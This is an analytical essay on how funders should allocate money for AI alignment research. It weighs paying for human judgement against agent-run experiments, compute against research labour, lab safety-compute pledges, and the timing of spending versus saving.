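Suppose a funder has $300,000 and one senior researcher, who can turn ten vague worries a year into questions that an experiment could answer. If an experiment costs $100,000, the funder can pay for three, and seven questions go unanswered. A second senior researcher would only add more unanswered questions. If an experiment costs $880, answering all ten costs $8,800, and a second researcher would double the number of answers.

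This assumes that only people can supply good questions. If agents can supply them too, funding the second researcher buys something agents could provide cheaply. Most disagreement about what to fund now is about which human contributions agents can't yet replace.

### Paying for people who choose directions

David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that execution is no longer the main bottleneck. He divides alignment work into four kinds:

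- Specified execution, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model.
- Open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test for sycophancy.
- Formalisation, which turns a vague concern into a precise question. Someone might define "deceptive alignment" exactly enough to be confident that a test for it measures the right thing.
- Strategic judgement, such as deciding which research directions deserve more people.

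In March 2026, Africa expected agents to take over nearly all execution of specified tasks within 6 to 12 months. He expected AI to make formalisation perhaps twice as productive, but no more than that within 18 months. He therefore argues that grantmakers should stop paying for execution and fund open-ended technical work and formalisation. He also wants the field to hire many more researchers with good judgement and build tools that let them direct agents, though he has low confidence in the hiring advice.

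He thought mathematical work might take 6 to 12 months longer to automate than machine-learning experiments. By October, OpenAI's model had produced hundreds of results on open problems in mathematics, so the delay, if there was one, was short. But people had already stated those problems precisely, and Africa expects humans to keep doing that work.

Anthropic's August study counts against his view. Ideas from 28 safety researchers made little difference to agents' scores, but they should have helped if agents mainly lack judgement. *TasteVal* also counts against his view, because Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts did.

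In both studies, though, someone had already decided what to score, and the experts only had to find ways to raise the score. The 28 researchers were also fairly new to the field. Anthropic's finding is a good reason not to pay people for ideas about a problem that agents can already grade. It is much weaker evidence on whether to pay a senior researcher to find the next problem. Meta's agent, for example, built a much harder benchmark when people gave it detailed directions and sources.

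A more practical objection is that funders have to recognise good judgement before they can pay for it. Reviewers who agree about an investigator may only be relying on the investigator's reputation. A funder could give each candidate about $10,000, enough for eleven 40-hour agent runs, to investigate questions they choose. Reviewers who didn't know the candidates' names could then judge what each had learned.

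Ending funding for execution could also leave fewer senior researchers in the future, since people usually develop judgement by doing research under someone who already has it. I would keep paying for some junior posts, but have the newcomers direct agents and check their work instead of writing every program themselves. Not all execution is cheap yet, either. Africa reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt still sees a key shortage of people who can carry out research intelligently.

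### Using theory to decide what to test

Resolution, which received Coefficient's $160 million grant, combines theory with heavy spending on automation. Its founders think theory gives better ways to filter research directions than experiments alone, and they consider one proof worth a thousand experiments.

Whether a proof is a good buy depends on how much the experiments cost. A proof that takes a theorist a year costs about $270,000, so it is cheaper than a thousand experiments only if they cost more than $270 each. A thousand of the August study's $10 tests would cost $10,000, while a thousand 40-hour runs would cost $880,000.

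Cost is a secondary attraction, however. Resolution seeks reasons to believe that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can stage beforehand. More tests of the same kind may never provide those reasons.

Its founders don't expect to prove that real neural networks are safe. They hope to prove guarantees for idealised training, bring actual training as close to the ideal as they can, and use experiments to find out where the theory fails. Theory and experiments can catch different mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 research directions are sound, and 80% of the sound directions and 20% of the others would pass each kind of check. Using one check would leave 26 directions, 8 of them sound. Using both would leave 10, about 6 of them sound, provided the checks' errors are independent.

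The founders acknowledge that all their research bets could fail and that automation may not work in time. They also say that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how labs train their largest models. A large new organisation may also take experienced researchers away from smaller groups.

Proofs, like experiments, are getting easier to produce. If agents can prove theorems, the scarce skill is choosing definitions and theorems that capture the real problem. Resolution therefore needs many of the same people that Africa recommends funders support.

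### Paying for better measures

Cotton-Barratt would not prioritise speeding up the automation of empirical alignment research. This research needs much the same skills as capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful, so he expects automation of both to arrive at the same time. He would prepare for that by improving the measures that agents will be asked to optimise.

He also favours automating conceptual work, even though this could help people develop dangerous technologies. Funders could pay for collections of good conceptual research to train models on, software that gets better arguments out of existing models, or benchmarks of conceptual skill. If AI could do conceptual research well, he thinks it could plan most of the remaining alignment work.

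One reason to value empirical automation more highly, according to Carlsmith, is that automated empirical researchers could run a huge number of tests on ways to automate the rest of alignment research, including the conceptual part. If so, waiting for empirical automation to arrive would also delay the work Cotton-Barratt most wants.

Part of this disagreement goes away if a funder distinguishes building better research agents from using the ones that exist. Labs already have plenty of reason to build better agents, so charitable money adds little to that work and may speed up capabilities. They have less reason to run existing agents on alignment problems that don't affect a product, so a grant for those runs can be worthwhile even if Cotton-Barratt is right.

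Empirical research may also depend on conceptual work more than its advocates expect. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that conceptual progress matters a great deal in ordinary science too. The commenter gives the example of looking up how quickly the brain reabsorbs various neurotransmitters and finding numbers that disagree widely. More measurements won't settle a disagreement like that if the researchers were measuring different things.

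### Can research labour replace compute?

If agents can make up for a shortage of chips by planning better experiments, funders should buy agent time. If they can't, funders should buy chips. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. With research labour L, compute C and equal weights on both, a standard formula is

output = [½L^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½C^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

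When σ is close to 0, output depends on whichever input is scarcer. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(L × C). Above 1, each input can replace the other fairly well. Suppose L and C both start at 1, and agents then multiply research labour by 100:

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Further gain from doubling compute |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 98% |
| 1 | 10 | 41% |
| 2 | 30 | 8% |

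The best direct estimates disagree about which row applies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that compute and labour were strong substitutes in their main model. But σ fell to about zero when they accounted for the growing demands of running experiments at the scale of the largest models. Their data on research compute and wages were limited.

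Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster with 900 times as much research labour, if compute grew as usual. In the formula above, that range fits a σ between about 0.5 and just under 1. The interviews date from March 2024, before agents could do much of this work, and the interviewees came from Forethought's own contacts.

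They expected extra labour to help small experiments the most, because writing the code is most of their cost. But some methods don't work on small models, and using the extra labour to run more small tests can't get around that. For example, training on human ratings works on GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-2.

Some newer models treat human labour as a possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements, so tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. It leaves out experimental compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the related point that running more AI workers adds less if the number of people stays the same. Both papers describe what would follow from a bottleneck but don't measure its size.

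Recent progress at Anthropic doesn't settle the matter either. The company develops AI about twice as fast as it did a year ago, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The speedup could reflect more chips as well as more AI labour.

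For alignment, σ probably differs from project to project. Agents can replace a lot of human labour when a fault appears in a small model and can be scored. Studying a fault that appears only in the largest models requires compute, however many agents plan the study. A funder could ask each applicant what they would do with another $50,000 of compute, and what they would do with another colleague. The more convincing answer shows whether compute or labour is limiting the project.

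### Compute and model access for outsiders

Thinking Machines Lab offers outsiders credits worth up to $50,000, which it hopes they will use to study whether a model's safeguards survive retraining meant to remove them, and whether training on a narrow task can cause bad behaviour elsewhere. The lab's *Safety Research Grants* asks for only a one-page project summary, CVs and contact details, and promises a review within a week of the deadline.

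Other funders, such as the Alignment Project, offer both compute and cash. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited requests for anything from credits for using AI models to seed money for a new organisation.

At the prices ByteDance's team paid, $50,000 would cover the GPU time for four post-training projects. That could make a large difference to a small group with a good experiment ready, but it would do little for a theorist who is still looking for the right question. Cash is usually a better grant than compute credits because the recipient can spend it on whatever is in short supply, unless a supplier will give away far more in credits than it would in money.

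Outsiders can generally buy ordinary compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. But their combined share may grow a lot within a few years.

Access to unreleased models is harder to buy. Labs may refuse to share their strongest models with a group that can't protect them, and good security is expensive for a team of five. A funder could pay for one secure site and its staff, then let several small groups use it. The site would help only if labs agreed to provide the models, so the funder should get that agreement before paying for it.

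### What labs give to safety work

In July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to its new Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control AI more capable than people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips, and the company disbanded it in May 2024.

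A New Yorker investigation put the Superalignment team's share of compute at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI later denied promising the compute to Superalignment in particular and described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety.

The promise could have meant very different amounts of compute. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% in each. It also covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured. If the company's compute had doubled every year, 20% of the original amount each year would have come to about 5% of its four-year total, and 5% each year would have come to about 1.3%.

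Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research and development used 70% of the company's compute, safety work would have used about 4% of the total. That week may not be typical, and the estimate is Anthropic's own. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to check figures like this.

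OpenAI's more recent figure of 20% is the extra compute used to monitor what models do, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Monitoring may prevent accidents, but it doesn't give researchers 20% of the chips for experiments.

Labs could also inflate their safety share by relabelling capabilities research as safety research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose regular public reports that count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather label some harmless work as capabilities research than let a lab disguise capabilities research as safety.

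Those strict rules suit an agreement to slow AI development, but they would understate how much useful safety research a lab does. To judge a lab's support for alignment, I would want both figures, along with short descriptions of randomly chosen projects, where a project's chance of being chosen is proportional to its compute. Dean and Larsen suggest sampling about 30 projects. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest inputs to verify. But it is easier to verify how many chips ran than what the work was for.

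*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan's own model starts with 50% of compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. In this model, the speed of capabilities research rises with the square root of its compute, so moving five percentage points of compute from capabilities to safety would double safety compute and slow capabilities research by about 5%.

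The 5% starting share and the square root are assumptions, but they show why a lab might be able to double a small safety budget without falling far behind its rivals. A lab could also take the compute from serving customers. In Gan's baseline, taking at least some of it from capabilities research is better than taking it all from customers when that research uses more than about 64% of compute, because slowing the research then affects customers relatively little. According to one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

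A lab that makes a new compute pledge should state the dates, the number of GPU-hours and who may use them, so that the research budget doesn't depend on one person's influence. Kahn's sources said that when Ilya Sutskever left, Superalignment lost the only member with enough influence to get it compute.

### Grants that labs would not make

Outside money adds most where labs would otherwise do nothing. If a project is worth v, and q is the chance that a lab would do it and publish the results anyway, then

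value added by the grant = v × (1 − q)

Suppose a better jailbreak defence is worth 100, but a lab has an 80% chance of developing and publishing one without a grant. Funding it then adds an expected 20. Funding a theory project worth 40 that has only a 10% chance of lab support adds 36. Publication matters because other researchers can't use a result that a lab keeps to itself.

Labs have the clearest advantage in research that needs their newest models and large amounts of compute. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* agrees, and argues that independent researchers are especially useful for conceptual and theoretical work that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. Labs do sometimes pay for such work. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, whose subjects include game theory, cryptography and cognitive science, for projects that the fund's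 reviewers had already vetted. But one contribution of that size is little reason to expect labs to fund the whole field.

Theory and formalisation therefore look like good uses of outside money, particularly where a few more people could give a small approach a fair trial. I would also fund independent benchmarks and audits. Labs need their own tests, but they benefit when their models pass, so someone else should pay for hidden tests and for repeating a lab's most important safety experiments. Resolution's founders chose independence partly so they could speak out if their research suggested alignment was very hard.

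Safety research on open-weight models is also underfunded. A company that keeps its models private has little commercial reason to study how people might remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Thinking Machines releases open-weight models and pays for some of this research, but its largest grants wouldn't support one researcher for a year at the rate Anthropic paid its experts.

Paying people to run standard tests by hand now makes little sense, but ordinary engineering can still deserve a grant if many groups will use it. For example, a funder could pay one person to maintain a shared testing system for twenty small groups. This could save each group from building its own, and a lab has no particular reason to maintain one for them.

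Funders should consider the price of the work as well as the chance that a lab would do it anyway. If a $10 agent test has an 80% chance of repeating something a lab will publish, the funder pays an average of $50 for each test that adds something new, which may still be a bargain. At the same chance of repetition, a researcher whose time costs $270,000 a year would cost $1.35 million for each year that added something new. Funders should therefore be much more careful about competing with labs for people than about duplicating their cheap experiments.

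## Whether to spend now or wait for cheaper research

At $880 each, 1,000 agent runs cost $880,000 today. If the price halves every six months, the same money will buy 4,000 runs in a year and 16,000 in two years, and the agents will probably be better by then. A funder that only wanted to run as many experiments as possible would keep its money for now, but it would have the same reason to wait every year that the price kept falling.

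### When a late start finishes first

Astronomers once had this problem with computers. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when researchers should put off a long calculation and buy a faster machine later. Suppose a job takes N months on today's machine, and machines at the same price double in speed every τ months. Researchers who wait s months before buying one will finish after

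finish time = s + N × 2^(−s/τ)

The first month of waiting costs a month and shortens the calculation by about N × (ln 2)/τ months. Waiting therefore pays only if

N > τ / ln 2

If computing power doubles every 18 months, as in one form of Moore's law, any job that would take less than 26 months on today's computers should start at once. If it doubled every six months, the limit would be about nine months. For longer jobs, the best wait is (τ/ln 2) × ln(N × (ln 2)/τ), where τ is the doubling time and N is how long the job would take if it started now. With an 18-month doubling time, a job of 41.2 months should wait a year, after which it takes 26 months and finishes about three months sooner than if it had started at once.

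The rule assumes that researchers keep the machine they start with. Funders rent AI agents, so a project can begin with today's model and switch whenever a better one appears. If it switches continuously, it finishes after (τ/ln 2) × ln(1 + N × (ln 2)/τ) months. For a job that would take 24 months at today's speed:

| Speed doubles every | Shortest job worth delaying | Best wait for the 24-month job | Finish after that wait | Finish if it starts now and upgrades |
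|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 26 months | None | 24 months | 17 months |
| 12 months | 17 months | 6 months | 23 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 9 months | 9 months | 17 months | 11 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months | 8 months |

Starting now and upgrading gives the earliest answer in every row. Most agent experiments take only days, so delaying them wouldn't help even without upgrades. Waiting for cheaper research can save money, but it is a poor way to get an answer sooner.

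The saving from waiting is also uncertain. *Simulations* (2012), which gives the same rule, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Alignment experiments don't even have a long price record to extrapolate from. Cheaper agents would also save little on projects like ByteDance's, where chips account for most of the cost.

### When waiting saves enough money

A funder that can afford every worthwhile project should compare what a month's delay saves with what it loses. If the cost c falls by a fraction g each month and the value v of the result falls by a fraction d, delay pays only if

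v/c < g/d

When the price halves every six months, it falls by about 11% a month (g). If a result loses 2% of its value each month, the funder should delay an $880 run only if the result is worth less than about $4,800, so only marginal projects are worth delaying.

A funder with a tight budget has more reason to wait, because the money for one run now would pay for more than one later. On these figures, each month of waiting lets it buy about 12% more runs, but makes each result worth 2% less. Waiting therefore looks attractive for as long as prices keep falling, but only if later runs can replace earlier ones.

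Funders often can't simply wait for research to get cheaper, because early results show which later experiments are worth running. Imagine two benchmarks whose scores correlate with real alignment at 0.2 and 0.6, and a funder that doesn't know which is which. If it waits a year, picks one at random and tests 4,000 methods, it can expect the winner to be 1.45 standard deviations better than an average method. If it spends $88,000 now to find out which benchmark is better, it can still afford 3,600 tests in a year, and can expect the winner to be 2.16 standard deviations better.

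### Work that more agents can't hurry

Some research is serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before, however many agents a team has. If a project has a serial part of a months and a part of b months that gets faster every year, then

finish time = s + a + b × 2^(−s/τ)

The serial part takes the same time whenever the project starts, so waiting leads to an earlier finish only if the experiment time, b, exceeds τ/ln 2. Suppose a two-year theory project needs 18 months of hiring, thinking and argument and six months of experiments, and experiments double in speed every six months. The team should start now, because six months of experiments is below the limit of about 8.7 months. The simple rule, applied to the full two years, would delay the start by nine months, and the project would finish about five months later than if it started now.

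New organisations have a lot of serial work to do. *we need unhobbled donors*, a May 2026 post by someone who works in AI safety communications and policy, argues that groups need years to build a track record and earn the trust of labs and governments, and that new researchers need time before they are useful. It also says good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision. The post is mainly about politics and public campaigns, but an alignment group that needs access to a lab's private models also has to earn that lab's trust.

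Grantmaking takes time to expand too. 80,000 Hours warns that with too few grantmakers, much of the new money could take years to deploy. If funders saved $10 billion and tried to give it away in one year, they would need about 300 grantmakers, even if each handled $33 million. AI might do much of that work by then, but funders would be trusting it with far more money than they had ever given away.

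### Early and late forecasts

Research results may be worth very little if they arrive after dangerous AI systems do, so a funder has to guess how much time is left. Forecasts of when AI will match the best AI researchers are a rough guide. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published its forecasting model. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By November, in the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot.

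Other forecasters have expected slower progress. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* cites a study in which experts gave a 20% chance that AI research would be three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Those numbers now look low, since METR estimates that Anthropic already develops AI about twice as fast as it did a year ago.

The next table compares waiting a year with spending now, assuming that the deadline has the same chance of arriving each month until it does, that results are worthless afterwards, and that the price of a run halves every six months. A figure above 1 means that waiting is better.

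| Kind of work | Median deadline in 1 year | In 3 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that doesn't get cheaper | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Finding the best method on one benchmark, with 4,000 tests instead of 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Separate problems, each worth the same | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

In the second row, the benchmark has a correlation of 0.4 with real alignment. Running four times as many tests improves the winner by only 12%, so waiting is better only if the median deadline is more than about six years away. In the third row, four times as many runs solve four times as many problems, so waiting looks good even with a short deadline, as long as experts can check that many results.

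A constant monthly risk is also a simplification. A funder that is sure it has two years can delay a 40-hour run for most of that time, but it has to start a two-year research programme today. If a lab needs another six months to adopt the result, the programme should have started six months ago.

Alignment research may also get cheaper too late to help. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates ten research areas on how easily AI could speed them up. Capabilities research averages 6.45 out of 10 and safety research 5.21. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04, mainly because it is hard to tell whether theorists are making progress. If that order is right, a funder who waits for cheap alignment theory will get it after more capable models have arrived.

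These ratings came from about a week's work and depend on the author's choice of weights. One commenter expects measurement to slow capabilities research, because testing an AI that can work for months takes months, while many alignment tasks will stay short. OpenAI's mathematical results suggest that agents can speed up theory once somebody has stated the problem, so people mainly need to start early on choosing problems.

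### Saving for an intelligence explosion

Some philanthropists may do better by investing now and giving later. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that donors who expect very powerful AI could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100. He thinks most philanthropic money should be given during an "intelligence explosion", when AI speeds up its own development, rather than before it. AI could then do work that organisations now struggle to hire people for.

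Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that MacAskill estimated a large donor might want to give away 5% of its present budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, prefers 30–50%. It points out that other future donors already own AI shares, so their money will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion now might provide half of a year's philanthropic funding. If the donor instead waited while everyone's investments grew tenfold, the resulting $10 billion would be 1% of the $1 trillion the world would then give away each year.

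That comparison matters most when donors compete for a limited number of good people and projects. It matters less for agent runs, because at a fixed price $10 billion buys ten times as many runs as $1 billion, whatever other donors do. But other donors will probably pay for the best experiments too, and if they all try to rent chips at once, the price may rise.

The two sides also worry about different things. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill* explains that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so improving them may matter more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees has more reason to save. Another commenter quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects money to have much less effect during an intelligence explosion, because people will either have lost already or have plenty of funding. Mowshowitz's concern seems more relevant to alignment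 research meant to prevent an AI takeover, since methods have to be ready before a lab depends on them.

MacAskill himself worries that giving well on a large scale may require a long series of real-world lessons that AI can't speed up. He also thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. And people who save for years may stop wanting to give. As one remedy, he and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation.

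### When the money falls with AI shares

Money saved in AI shares could also lose much of its value. In October 2026, Chen asked roughly five people with relevant knowledge how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One thought the chance was "not that low" and would, if anything, have guessed higher than the 10% Claude had estimated.

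Future giving depends on the same companies. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Only part of that money would go to AI safety. Anthropic has since listed, but *we need unhobbled donors* points out that employees usually have to wait months after a listing before they can sell. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion without saying when it will spend it.

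Someone replied to Chen that a crash might not matter much, because money would be worth less if AI progress slowed. This is partly right, since slower progress would give researchers more time. But they would still need salaries, and a theory group that closes in a crash may not be able to rehire its staff later.

Funders could match their investments to what they plan to buy. Suppose a foundation has $100 million in AI shares and has promised researchers $60 million over five years. If the shares fell 80%, it would have only $20 million. If it sold $60 million of shares beforehand, it could keep its promises after the same fall and still have $8 million for other work. If the shares rose tenfold instead, the sale would have cost it $540 million in lost gains. AI shares are a better place for money meant for future agent runs, because the shares will probably do best if agents become very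 capable, which is when the funder would want to buy the most runs.

### Plans that spend now and keep a reserve

A funder doesn't have to choose one date for everything. Suppose it has $10 million, half for a theory project that takes three years and half for agent runs. If the price of a run falls from $880 to $55 over two years, the funder would have these results by the deadline:

| Plan | Deadline in 18 months | In 4 years | In 10 years |
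|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything now | 5,700 runs | 5,700 runs and the theory | 5,700 runs and the theory |
| Wait two years, then spend everything | Nothing | 91,000 runs | 91,000 runs and the theory |
| Start the theory and 10% of the run budget now, and spend the rest in two years | 570 runs | 82,000 runs and the theory | 82,000 runs and the theory |

The mixed plan does badly with the early deadline only if the funder sticks to its schedule. If the funder responds to new forecasts by releasing the reserve after six months, when a run costs $440, it gets about 10,800 runs, nearly twice as many as it would get by spending everything now. The funder should therefore review the reserve every few months and decide beforehand what would justify releasing it, such as a forecast of a much earlier deadline, a model that passes an agreed research test, or prices that stop falling.

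*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of Apollo Research, proposes reserving money and releasing it in stages as a group shows results. The group would first get about $5 million for a year, including $3 million for compute, to show that spending more on agents produces more safety. If it met a condition agreed in advance, it would get $14 million. After another success, perhaps only a few months later, it would get $108 million. Publicly promising the later money could attract founders who would otherwise start ordinary companies.

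One commenter objects that $100 million is a sizeable share of all the money for reducing AI risk, so the work would have to remove a sizeable share of the risk. Funding the work in stages helps, because the funder risks $19 million before deciding on the largest grant. The condition for that grant needs to be chosen carefully, because if agents only search for the best score on a benchmark with a correlation of 0.4, raising compute spending from $3 million to $100 million at $880 a run improves the winner only from 1.43 to 1.77. A better condition is the proposal's own example, which counts how many different signs of serious misalignment agents find inside a model, with an expert judging each one. But that count can't grow faster than experts can check the findings.

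*we need unhobbled donors* suggests that donors whose shares are locked up could give sooner by borrowing against future gifts, or by swapping with another donor who funds AI safety now in return for a later gift to a different cause. A loan makes a crash more dangerous, because the donor still owes the full amount after the shares fall. A swap avoids the debt, but the other donor has to trust that the later gift will come.

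In Gan's model, a lab loses little by committing a fixed share of its compute to safety before anyone knows which safety methods will work, unless the work also makes models more capable. When the compute comes from serving customers, the model schedules more of the safety work early. That schedule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but a lab can commit compute on this basis without first predicting which methods will succeed.
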